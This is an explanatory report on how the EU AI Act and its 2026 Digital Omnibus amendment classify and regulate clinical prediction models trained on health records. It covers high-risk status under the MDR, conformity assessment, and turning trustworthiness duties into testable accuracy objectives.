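# Trustworthiness requirements for clinical prediction models built from health records under the EU AI Act

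## Clinical prediction pipelines and the EU AI Act in outline

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have an event later, such as sepsis, hospital readmission or a harmful drug reaction. Hospitals and companies train many of these models on electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records that care providers keep on their patients. Clinicians and clerks create these records for care and billing, not for research, which causes many of the problems that developers face.

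In the European Union, many such models will have to meet the requirements of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common rules for artificial intelligence in all member states. These requirements are broad. For example, data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy "appropriate", but the Act gives no number for either. Developers therefore have to translate each requirement into an objective, which is a property of the pipeline precise enough to verify with a test or a document. This takes some knowledge of both model development and the law.

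### From the records to a risk estimate

The model is one part of a pipeline that runs from extracting records, through preparing data, training and testing, to the risk estimate that a doctor or nurse sees. For example, a hospital might want to estimate each inpatient's risk of a dangerous drug reaction, such as a severe bleed in a patient on a blood thinner. This hospital and all its figures are invented.

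Before using the data, the hospital's team has to decide which patients the model is for, when it makes its prediction, and what outcome it predicts over what period. The team chooses adults who stay for at least 24 hours. The model will run once per admission, at the 24-hour mark, and predict whether the patient will have a dangerous drug reaction in the hospital within the following seven days.

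By leaving out short stays, the team loses any evidence of how the model would perform on day-surgery patients. Setting the prediction at hour 24 also limits the model to information available by then. An antidote order on day three predicts a reaction very well, since doctors order antidotes after reactions, but that order does not exist at hour 24. Training or testing on such information is a form of leakage, the use of information that would not be available when the model makes its prediction, or that links the training data to the test data. A patient who goes home on day three and bleeds on day five will count as a patient without a reaction, because the hospital may never hear of the bleed.

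The team then extracts and codes the records. Prescriptions, laboratory results, diagnoses and nursing notes usually sit in separate tables, often from separate software, and the team has to link them by patient and time. It also has to map local names to standard codes, such as those of the International Classification of Diseases, and convert measurements to consistent units. For example, the value for creatinine, a common marker of kidney function, is 88.4 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre, so a column that mixes the two is useless. The outcome needs coding as well. Record systems seldom have a reliable field for dangerous drug reactions, so the team has to infer them from diagnosis codes, abnormal results and antidote orders, or pay pharmacists to read the charts.

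The team builds the input variables, also called predictors or features, from the coded records. The result is a table with one row per admission and one column per variable, such as age, the number of drugs ordered in the first 24 hours, the latest creatinine value, and the change in that value since admission. Many cells will be empty, usually because nobody ordered the test. The team can fill a gap with an estimate or add a column that marks the value as missing. A missing value can itself be informative, because doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about.

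Next the team splits the table into three sets. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to compare settings, such as how many successive yes-or-no questions a decision tree may contain. They use the test set only once the model is final, to measure its performance. All of a patient's admissions belong in the same set; otherwise the test partly measures how well the model performs on patients it was trained on. In the invented example, the test set holds 10,000 admissions, and in 500 of them (5%) the patient had the reaction.

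In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the estimates fit the outcomes in the training set closely. The model might be a logistic regression, a collection of decision trees or a neural network; the steps around it hardly change. In testing, the team looks at two properties above all. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks agree with the observed frequencies. A program that gave all 10,000 admissions a risk of 5% would match the overall frequency exactly and rank nobody. (Lawyers use "discrimination" for unfair treatment, which prediction researchers usually discuss under the name of bias.)

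Deployment connects the finished model to the live record system. At hour 24 of each admission, software gathers the inputs, computes the risk and shows it to the ward staff, either as a number or as an alert when the risk passes a threshold. The live data can differ from the archived data used for training. For instance, billing staff often enter diagnosis codes after discharge, so a code that appears in every archived record may be missing when the model runs.

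### Two meanings of "validation"

The Act uses "validation data" as machine learning does, to mean data for tuning. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data for fitting a system's learnable parameters. Validation data are for evaluating the trained system and for "tuning its non-learnable parameters and its learning process". The validation set may be separate or part of the training set, and the split may be fixed or variable, so developers can use cross-validation, holding back a different part of the data in each round. Testing data are for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

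In medicine, validating a model means testing it. The "validation cohort" in a clinical paper is normally a group of patients whose data was not used to build the model, and external validation means testing a finished model on patients from another place, setting or period. The invented hospital's 10,000 admissions are therefore testing data under the Act, but would be called a validation cohort in most medical journals.

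The confusion does most harm when a clinician reads "validated" in the medical sense and mistakes a tuning score for the result of an independent test. Suppose a developer tries fifty settings, keeps the one that scores best on the validation set, and reports that score as the model's validation. The score will tend to overstate the model's performance, because the setting was chosen partly for how well it fit chance features of those patients.

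### The Act in outline

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two years later, the European Parliament and Council amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI (the "Omnibus"). Many papers on clinical prediction and the Act describe the text before this amendment.

The Act's rules depend on a system's risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. The EU bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency requirements, and the Act sets no rules for minimal-risk systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I or a safety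 component of one. Those laws include the regulations on medical devices (2017/745, the MDR) and on in vitro diagnostic devices (2017/746, the IVDR). Determining which clinical prediction models fall into either group requires some analysis.

Prediction researchers use "risk" to mean the probability of an event in a patient, while Article 3 of the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The drug-reaction model could estimate that a patient's risk is low and still be a high-risk system under the Act.

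The duties depend on the role a person or organisation has. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses a system professionally. If a company sells the drug-reaction model under its own brand, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital builds the model for its own wards, it is both, because supply "for own use" counts as putting a system into service.

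The Act largely exempts research. Article 2, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A team that only trains a model on old records and publishes a paper therefore has no high-risk duties, but this changes once someone uses the model on hospital wards.

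The requirements for high-risk systems stand in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 contains the general duty to comply, and the seven articles after it contain the substance. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, they come down to this:

- Under *Article 9*, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.
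- *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the provider must have it ready before the system goes on the market or into service, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *High-risk AI systems*.
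- Under *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events automatically, in logs, over its lifetime.
- *Article 13* obliges the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its performance and limitations, and the reading of its output.
- Under *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system, which includes the power to disregard or override its output.
- *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

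Much of this depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 10 requires the data to suit that purpose, and Article 9 requires the same of the test thresholds. Article 3 defines it as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes them in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. For the invented model, the intended purpose would consist mostly of the team's initial decisions about the patients (adults who stay at least a day), the time of prediction (hour 24), the outcome (a dangerous drug reaction) and the window (seven days). If the team changes one of these, it changes which patients the data have to represent and what the declared accuracy refers to. A brochure that recommends the model for children's wards would also widen the intended purpose, even though the training data contain only adults.

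### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, Articles 8 to 15 are not yet binding. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. Papers written before the Omnibus usually give those dates. The table is based on the Omnibus and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
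| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, without the high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify lighter duties for some Annex I products |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

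The Omnibus is dated 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, says the Omnibus was adopted on 29 May. That date must be a mistake, since the Official Journal lists the Parliament's position under 16 June and the Council's decision under 29 June.

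Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in the Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

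Under Article 111(2), as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before its date of application falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model if the design is unchanged. For a hospital that retrains its model every year, the exemption therefore depends on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Article 3 does not define "public authority", so it is somewhat unclear whether this deadline applies to publicly run hospitals.

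The list of duties for medical devices may also become shorter. The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the MDR, the IVDR or another product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or higher protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Developers who start work now may not learn until August 2027 which requirements are limited.

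## Which clinical prediction models count as high-risk

Articles 8 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems, so developers must first establish whether their model is one. A model can qualify in two ways. Article 6(1) covers medical devices and other regulated products, and this includes most models that guide the care of individual patients. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, of which emergency triage matters most to hospitals.

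The official guidance on these rules is not binding. In *MDCG 2025-6*, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board jointly answer manufacturers' questions about the Act. Both groups consist of member-state representatives. The European Commission wrote its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover all kinds of regulated products, before the Omnibus became law. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

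### The test in Article 6(1)

A clinical prediction model is high-risk under Article 6(1) if three premises all hold:

1. The model is an AI system.
2. It is itself a medical device, or it is a safety component of one.
3. The device has to pass a conformity assessment by a third party before it goes on the market or into service.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The system does not have to keep learning after deployment. A model trained on thousands of admissions will normally qualify.

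Whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends for it. The MDR's list of medical purposes includes the prediction and prognosis of disease, so most clinical prediction models qualify. The drug-reaction model from the invented hospital estimates an individual patient's risk so that staff can act on it, which makes the model a device in its own right. Software that works mainly on laboratory test results may instead fall under the IVDR, which has its own classes, A to D.

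The third party in the last premise is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess whether products meet EU law. The MDR and IVDR determine which devices need one. MDCG explains that the device class determines whether the AI system is high-risk under the Act, but high-risk status never raises the device class.

### Rule 11 usually decides the matter

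Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR classifies software mostly by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause. The last two columns of the table follow MDCG guidance.

| What the software does | MDR class | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment that may cause death or an irreversible decline in health | III | Yes | Yes |
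| Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment that may cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention | IIb | Yes | Yes |
| Informs other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes | Yes |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | Yes | Yes |
| Serves any other medical purpose | I | No | No |

A doctor who sees a low predicted risk of a drug reaction may leave a patient on a blood thinner, and the patient may bleed to death. That possibility points to class III, although a manufacturer might argue for IIb. The choice affects the procedure under the MDR but not the model's status under the Act, because every class from IIa upwards needs a notified body.

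A model that is a device can therefore avoid high-risk status only if it falls in class I. That class is narrow because the model has to serve a medical purpose without informing decisions on diagnosis or treatment. One candidate is a readmission model that a hospital uses only to choose which patients get a phone call after discharge. If the nurse on the phone also uses the score to adjust medication, the argument for class I is much weaker. MDCG expects most AI devices to fall in class IIa or above, or class B or above under the IVDR. The lawyer Lölfing gives nearly the same rule of thumb in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

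MDCG places ordinary class I devices outside Article 6(1), but Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* states that self-certification cannot take class I medical software out of high-risk status. That seems doubtful. Certain product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers assess some products themselves only if they apply harmonised standards. The European Commission would treat those products as high-risk anyway, since a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not settle the classification. That reasoning does not carry over to class I software because, as *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes, the MDR does not make self-certification depend on harmonised standards.

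### Safety components after the Omnibus

The second premise can also hold for a model that is only part of a device, such as a patient monitor or an infusion pump, if the model is a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" because the European Parliament and Council feared that the old definition, which did not explain "safety function", would make systems high-risk without good reason.

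Under the amended Article 3(14), a component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component without this purpose still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But under Article 6(1b), any system whose failure would endanger health and safety remains a safety component.

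Suppose a patient monitor contains two AI components. One learns which screen layout each nurse prefers, and it is not a safety component. The other hides alarms that it predicts to be false. It is a safety component, even if the manufacturer advertises it as a convenience, because a wrong prediction could silence a real alarm. The European Commission includes false negatives and false positives among the failures to consider, provided that the danger is more than theoretical. Its example is software that saves energy by optimising combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

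The law firm Taylor Wessing welcomes the change as a way to keep purely ancillary features out of the high-risk category. The change makes little difference to stand-alone prediction models. The drug-reaction model, for example, is itself a device, so its classification doesn't depend on whether it is a safety component.

### Emergency triage and other uses in Annex III

Annex III lists high-risk systems by use, regardless of device class. Its point 5 covers systems that triage emergency patients, classify emergency calls, or prioritize ambulance dispatch. A model that ranks arrivals in an emergency department by their risk of deterioration is therefore high-risk. Point 5 also covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A company could adapt a model trained on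 health records to any of these uses.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so triage models can hardly qualify. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of an individual, such as health.

Most triage models are also medical devices. MDCG considers that Annex I alone should then apply, and the Omnibus has since confirmed part of this view by amending Article 43(3) so that the provider follows the conformity procedure for devices. The start date is less clear because a triage device falls under both annexes, which take effect at different times (December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for devices under Annex I). MDCG's view suggests the later date, but a cautious provider would prepare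 for the earlier one.

### A logistic regression score

Many clinical risk scores come from logistic regression, a method much older than the Act. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, such as age or creatinine, and the algorithm sets the coefficients b₀ to bₖ so that the probabilities fit the outcomes in the training data. If such a score is not an AI system, the first premise is false.

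The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system give conflicting indications about whether regression models qualify. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, including linear and logistic regression, on the ground that such systems do not go beyond basic data processing. But they also treat supervised learning (learning from examples with known outcomes) as a typical AI technique, and fitting a regression to past admissions is supervised learning. MDCG only repeats the legal definition and refers readers to those guidelines.

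The Omnibus's new Annex XIV lists the types of AI system for which notified bodies can seek designation, including machine-learning systems that process structured data, expert systems, and systems based on search and optimisation. The European Parliament and Council evidently did not reserve the term "AI system" for complex models, although the list is not a definition and does not mention regression.

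A developer who trains a logistic regression on health records should probably assume that the result is an AI system. This doesn't apply to a score that a panel of doctors sets by hand, with one point for age over 75 and another for kidney disease, because recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only execute rules set by people. Many published scores fall between these two cases, because a regression produced the points years ago but the software on the ward only adds them up. None of the guidance settles whether such software is an AI system.

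Whether a score counts as an AI system also matters less than it may seem, because a score that falls outside the Act on that ground can still be a medical device. If it guides treatment, a notified body must still assess it under the MDR.

### A model that exists only as research

The Act's research exclusion covers researchers who only publish a model's coefficients in a journal. If a hospital then programs the published formula into its record system and shows the result to doctors, the hospital, not the researchers, puts the system into service and becomes its provider.

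Researchers take on more legal risk when they offer a model through a website where doctors can enter a patient's values. The site is a working system, and supplying it for free can still count as placing it on the market. A label such as "for research use only" offers little protection if the site also explains how to treat patients with a high score, because the intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about the system.

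The research exclusion does not cover prospective trials that test a model in real-world conditions. MDCG counts a clinical investigation of a high-risk device as such testing. Article 60 allows providers to test systems under a real-world testing plan before they go on the market. It used to cover only Annex III systems, but the Omnibus extended it to medical devices and other Section A products. The device rules on clinical investigations also apply.

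### A model that a hospital builds for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution in the EU both makes and uses from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body. To qualify, the device must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must have an appropriate quality management system. The institution must not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

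If these conditions hold, the third premise fails, and MDCG concludes that the model is not high-risk. Other parts of the Act still apply, such as the prohibited practices. The hypothetical hospital could therefore use its drug-reaction model without meeting Articles 8 to 15, while a company selling an identical model, with the same risk to patients, would have to meet all of them. MDCG acknowledges that in-house AI devices carry their own risks and announces further guidance on them. The Commission's draft on Article 6(1) does not discuss them.

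A hospital loses the exemption if it passes the model to a partner hospital that is a separate legal entity. It may also lose the exemption without changing anything, if a company starts selling an equivalent product and the hospital can no longer justify using its own. The model is then regulated as an ordinary medical device, usually in class IIa or above, and is therefore high-risk.

A triage model that a hospital builds for its own emergency department appears to be high-risk through Annex III, because Article 6(2) does not require a notified body. MDCG's answer is based only on Article 6(1). It is uncertain which procedure such a model has to follow. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the Act normally prescribes an internal check by the provider. However, the amended Article 43(3) refers providers of systems that fall under both Annex I and Annex III to the device procedure, and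 the MDR has no such procedure for in-house devices.

### A tool that predicts missed appointments

A clinic may train a model on its records to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so that it can send reminders or book extra patients into likely gaps. The model predicts attendance rather than health and has no medical purpose. It is therefore neither a medical device nor part of one, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The European Commission does not regard service efficiency as a safety function, and its examples include billing controls and the processing of customers' claims, which are similar to scheduling.

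Whether a tool that predicts missed appointments is high-risk depends on how the clinic uses the predictions. If the clinic uses them to identify dialysis patients who would be endangered by missing an appointment, and changes their treatment as a result, the tool may count as a medical device. If a public body used them to decide who may receive a healthcare service at all, point 5 of Annex III could apply. Overbooking can also be unfair to patients, for example if people with insecure jobs miss more appointments and are therefore given the most crowded slots, but this alone does not make the tool high-risk.

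### A model already in use before August 2028

Under the Omnibus, the exemption for systems already in use also covers further copies. MDCG took the opposite view in its 2025 guidance. It reasoned that "placing on the market" refers to each individual product, so a copy sold after the deadline (then 2 August 2027) would have to comply.

MDCG's answer is out of date on this point, because Recital 39 of the Omnibus takes the opposite approach. Under the recital, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model was supplied. If a company lawfully supplies its sepsis model to one private hospital in June 2028, it can keep supplying the same version to other private hospitals in 2030 without meeting Articles 8 to 15. A significant design change ends the exemption, so companies have a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged. That is not always good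 for a prediction model, since patients and treatments change.

### Conformity assessment and the supply of notified bodies

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk prediction model follows the MDR or IVDR procedure, and the notified body checks compliance with Articles 8 to 15 and the Act's quality management rules as part of that procedure. The provider therefore does not need a separate certificate under the AI Act, and can keep a single set of technical documentation for both laws.

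According to MDCG, the usual sampling rules for devices still apply to this check. Before issuing a certificate, the notified body must examine the technical documentation of at least one representative device per generic group in class IIb, and per category of devices in class IIa. It may therefore certify a manufacturer's similar class IIa models without reading the file of each one, which makes a certificate weaker evidence about an individual model than a buyer might assume.

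Notified bodies may also lack capacity, because they need staff who understand training data and model testing, and the Act requires a separate designation. In the meantime, the Omnibus allows bodies already notified under the MDR or IVDR to assess high-risk AI, provided that the authorities have checked them against certain requirements of the Act. These bodies must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. They can use a single application for both laws where the device legislation provides for one.

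Recital 18 describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the high-risk rules apply to devices. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applications but no end date for the power. A notified body whose application is still pending in early 2028, when demand for assessments peaks, could continue to assess AI devices if only the article counts, but not if the recital's limit applies. Manufacturers would benefit from asking their notified body early when it intends to apply and for which types of system. For the drug-reaction model, the relevant codes in Annex XIV would be those for medical devices and for machine learning on structured data, plus the code for text if the model uses nursing notes.

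### One set of rules or two

Manufacturers complain mainly about having to satisfy two laws at once. For products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the product law has to impose the high-risk requirements. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, but the Council's position prevailed and they stayed in Section A.

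In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe argues that high-risk AI requirements for medical technology should apply only through the MDR and IVDR. It says these regulations already set rigorous safety and performance requirements, and that a second layer adds complexity and administrative work without raising the standard, and may delay patients' access to new technology. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that panellists at a conference in Barcelona also asked for a more streamlined framework.

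The association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, some of which are notified bodies, opposes a purely sectoral route. The main argument for keeping the Act's requirements is that the MDR and IVDR address the risks of medical software but, as MDCG points out, do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency among these risks. They maintain that the Act complements product law without duplicating it.

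Both sides are partly right, because the overlap varies by requirement. The two laws have much the same requirements for risk management and quality management, so the manufacturers' complaint is plausible there, although the Act already lets them integrate the two sets of procedures. The MDR has no direct counterpart to Article 10's detailed rules on training data or to the duty to build in automatic logging. Removing those requirements would lower the standard unless equivalent rules were added to the MDR at the same time.

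The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, but the Commission has to write requirements that reflect those of the Act into the Machinery Regulation, and they have to apply by 2 August 2028. The move is therefore not the exemption that MedTech Europe describes. A similar move for medical devices would put the requirements in a different law and might change their detail, but it would not have to abolish them.

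For now, the compromise is the Commission's power under Article 2(13) to limit duplicated requirements, which it must do through delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Some early summaries wrongly call these implementing acts. The difference matters because the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months of receiving it, and either can extend this period by another three. If the Commission uses all its time, manufacturers may not have a final list until November 2027 or February 2028. Until such an act is in force, they have to plan for both sets of requirements in full. The power covers requirements only up to Article 25, so it cannot reduce hospitals' duties as deployers under Article 26.

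### The revision of the device rules

The dispute has now moved to the revision of the MDR and IVDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 in COM(2025) 1023. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework and apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would handle AI-specific requirements within the ordinary conformity assessment. The industry sought largely the same changes in the Omnibus but did not get them.

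The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version of the revision that largely keeps the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The revision still needs the agreement of both Parliament and Council.

The revision could affect prediction models in two ways. First, if the MDR and IVDR move to Section B, a class IIa model would still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Articles 8 to 15 would no longer apply to it directly. Second, Osborne Clarke notes that the proposed changes to the classification rules for medical software may affect which products need a notified body. A model that dropped from class IIa to class I and did not need a notified body would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), but a model that dropped from class III to IIb would still be.

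Models whose errors do little harm, such as a readmission score that prompts a phone call, have the best chance of leaving the high-risk category. Under a rule based on potential harm, models for sepsis or severe bleeding would probably stay in it. Triage models would remain high-risk under Annex III even if they were in class I, unless lawmakers also changed that annex.

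## From trustworthiness to objectives that can be checked

The requirements for high-risk systems grew out of an ethical idea. Under Article 1, one of the Act's purposes is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, count more than 20 uses of "trustworthy", "trust" and related words in the Act. Article 3 defines dozens of terms but not "trustworthy", which takes its meaning mostly from an older, non-binding document.

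### The seven requirements of 2019

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) lists the seven requirements that the group derived from this definition. The right-hand column of the table is only an approximate match, because the Act does not assign its articles to the requirements.

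| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest binding rule |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 for data governance, EU data protection law for privacy |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10(2), on bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 8 to 15 |
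| Accountability | Article 17, on quality management |

The guidelines came with a draft checklist, which the expert group revised and released in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Some health projects have since applied it. Developers use ALTAI to assess their own systems under each of the seven headings, but it has no pass mark. One question in the 2019 draft, for example, was whether developers could measure if their system was making an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". A developer could answer yes without saying how many inaccurate predictions would be unacceptable.

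The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and Articles 8 to 15 turned much of this material into law. Recital 27 still lists the seven requirements, as non-binding principles.

### Trust, compliance and acceptable risk

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is what justifies it. The two do not always match, since nurses may ignore an accurate model because an earlier one raised too many false alarms, or rely on a poor model because it looks professional. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. A provider therefore does not have to prove that doctors trust its model. If anything, Article 14 addresses the opposite problem of users relying on the output too readily.

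Some philosophers think that software cannot be trusted, only relied on, because it has no intentions. Ho and Caals illustrate the difference with a hospital that has complete, up-to-date procedures. It may be reliable, but patients might still not trust it if they doubt that the staff care about them. *Keep Trusting* notes that there is still no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy. This dispute makes little difference to developers, because reliability is the part they can test.

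Legal compliance is narrower than trustworthiness, since the guidelines treat lawfulness as only one of its three components. A model that a hospital builds for itself may be excellent even though it is exempt from Articles 8 to 15. A model could also meet all of those articles without benefiting patients, because none of them requires evidence that patients fare better when doctors use it. The clinical evaluation under the MDR covers that question.

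Calling a system's risk acceptable means judging that the harm it may still cause is tolerable. Laux and colleagues argue that the EU has confused this judgement with trustworthiness. They base this on the 2021 proposal for the Act, which banned systems with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and relied on an assessment before market entry to ensure trustworthiness. A system would thus count as trustworthy once experts had found its risks acceptable.

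Laux and colleagues object that whether a risk is acceptable depends on values, yet the proposal left the decision mainly to developers, who want to sell their product, and gave the people exposed to the risk no defined role. They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing controls, communication and accountability, so a label applied at launch is not enough. The label may also fail to produce trust. They reviewed 71 papers on trust in public-sector AI, 33 of them empirical, and none of the empirical studies had participants from the EU. In one, from Japan, more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing care plan when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human has almost no influence on the result.

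Ho and Caals's account of digital health offers the best reply. Nobody can examine every system they depend on, so people need indirect signs of trustworthiness. They regard the Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness" and treat trustworthiness as a property of the whole arrangement of providers, deployers and authorities. On this reading, a finding of acceptable risk is one piece of evidence among several. The Act's final text gives this reading some support, since the duties in Articles 9 and 15 apply throughout a system's life.

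The complaint that developers assess themselves is also weaker for most clinical prediction models, because a notified body has to check them. But the provider chooses and pays that body, and Laux and colleagues warn that it may be too lenient with its customers. Their first objection also remains, because Article 9 requires remaining risks to be "acceptable" without setting a standard for this, and it gives patients no part in the decision.

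### Four steps from a duty to evidence

No test can show directly that a model is trustworthy. Developers can, however, work from each legal duty towards something testable in four steps:

1. Find the duty and its exact wording.
2. Restate it as an objective for the pipeline.
3. Attach a measurable criterion, which consists of a metric, the patients to measure it on, and the result that counts as a pass.
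4. Produce the evidence that shows whether the pipeline meets the criterion.

For some duties, a document is enough evidence, but accuracy takes more work to show. Article 13, for example, lists what the instructions for use must contain, and a reviewer can check each item.

Suppose the team from the invented hospital founds a company to sell its drug-reaction model, so that the exemption for in-house devices no longer applies. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The model shows a probability and raises an alert when it passes a threshold, so the team has to consider the accuracy of both the probabilities and the alerts. Its written objective is that, in adults who have been in hospital for 24 hours, the predicted risks of a dangerous drug reaction within seven days agree with the observed frequencies, and the alerts identify most of the patients who will have one.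 The first part of the objective concerns calibration, and the second concerns sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags.

"Agree" and "most" are still vague. The third step has to replace them with numbers, and the Act does not supply any.

### Why the Act contains no numerical threshold

Articles 8 to 15 apply both to software that screens job applicants and to software that predicts sepsis. No single minimum accuracy could suit both, and a general minimum would mislead even within one hospital. In the team's test set, 5% of patients had a reaction, so a program that predicted "no reaction" for everyone would meet a legal minimum of 95% accuracy without identifying any of them. A useful model that raised some false alarms might fail to meet it.

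The Act therefore requires providers to take account of each system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (Article 8, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke). Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. These may help providers measure accuracy consistently, but Article 15(2) does not specify how much accuracy is enough.

Article 9(8) leaves that decision to the provider, who must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act does not explain "probabilistic thresholds", but the most natural reading is the minimum result required on each metric, which is separate from the predicted risk at which the model raises an alert.

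Because of this flexibility, two companies can sell similar models that they tested against different pass marks, and both may comply. Hospitals can still compare the models to some extent, because Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

### How Article 9 is meant to supply the numbers

Article 9 requires the provider to repeat a risk management cycle throughout the system's life. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, as well as any others that data collected after launch may reveal. Finally, it adopts measures against the identified risks.

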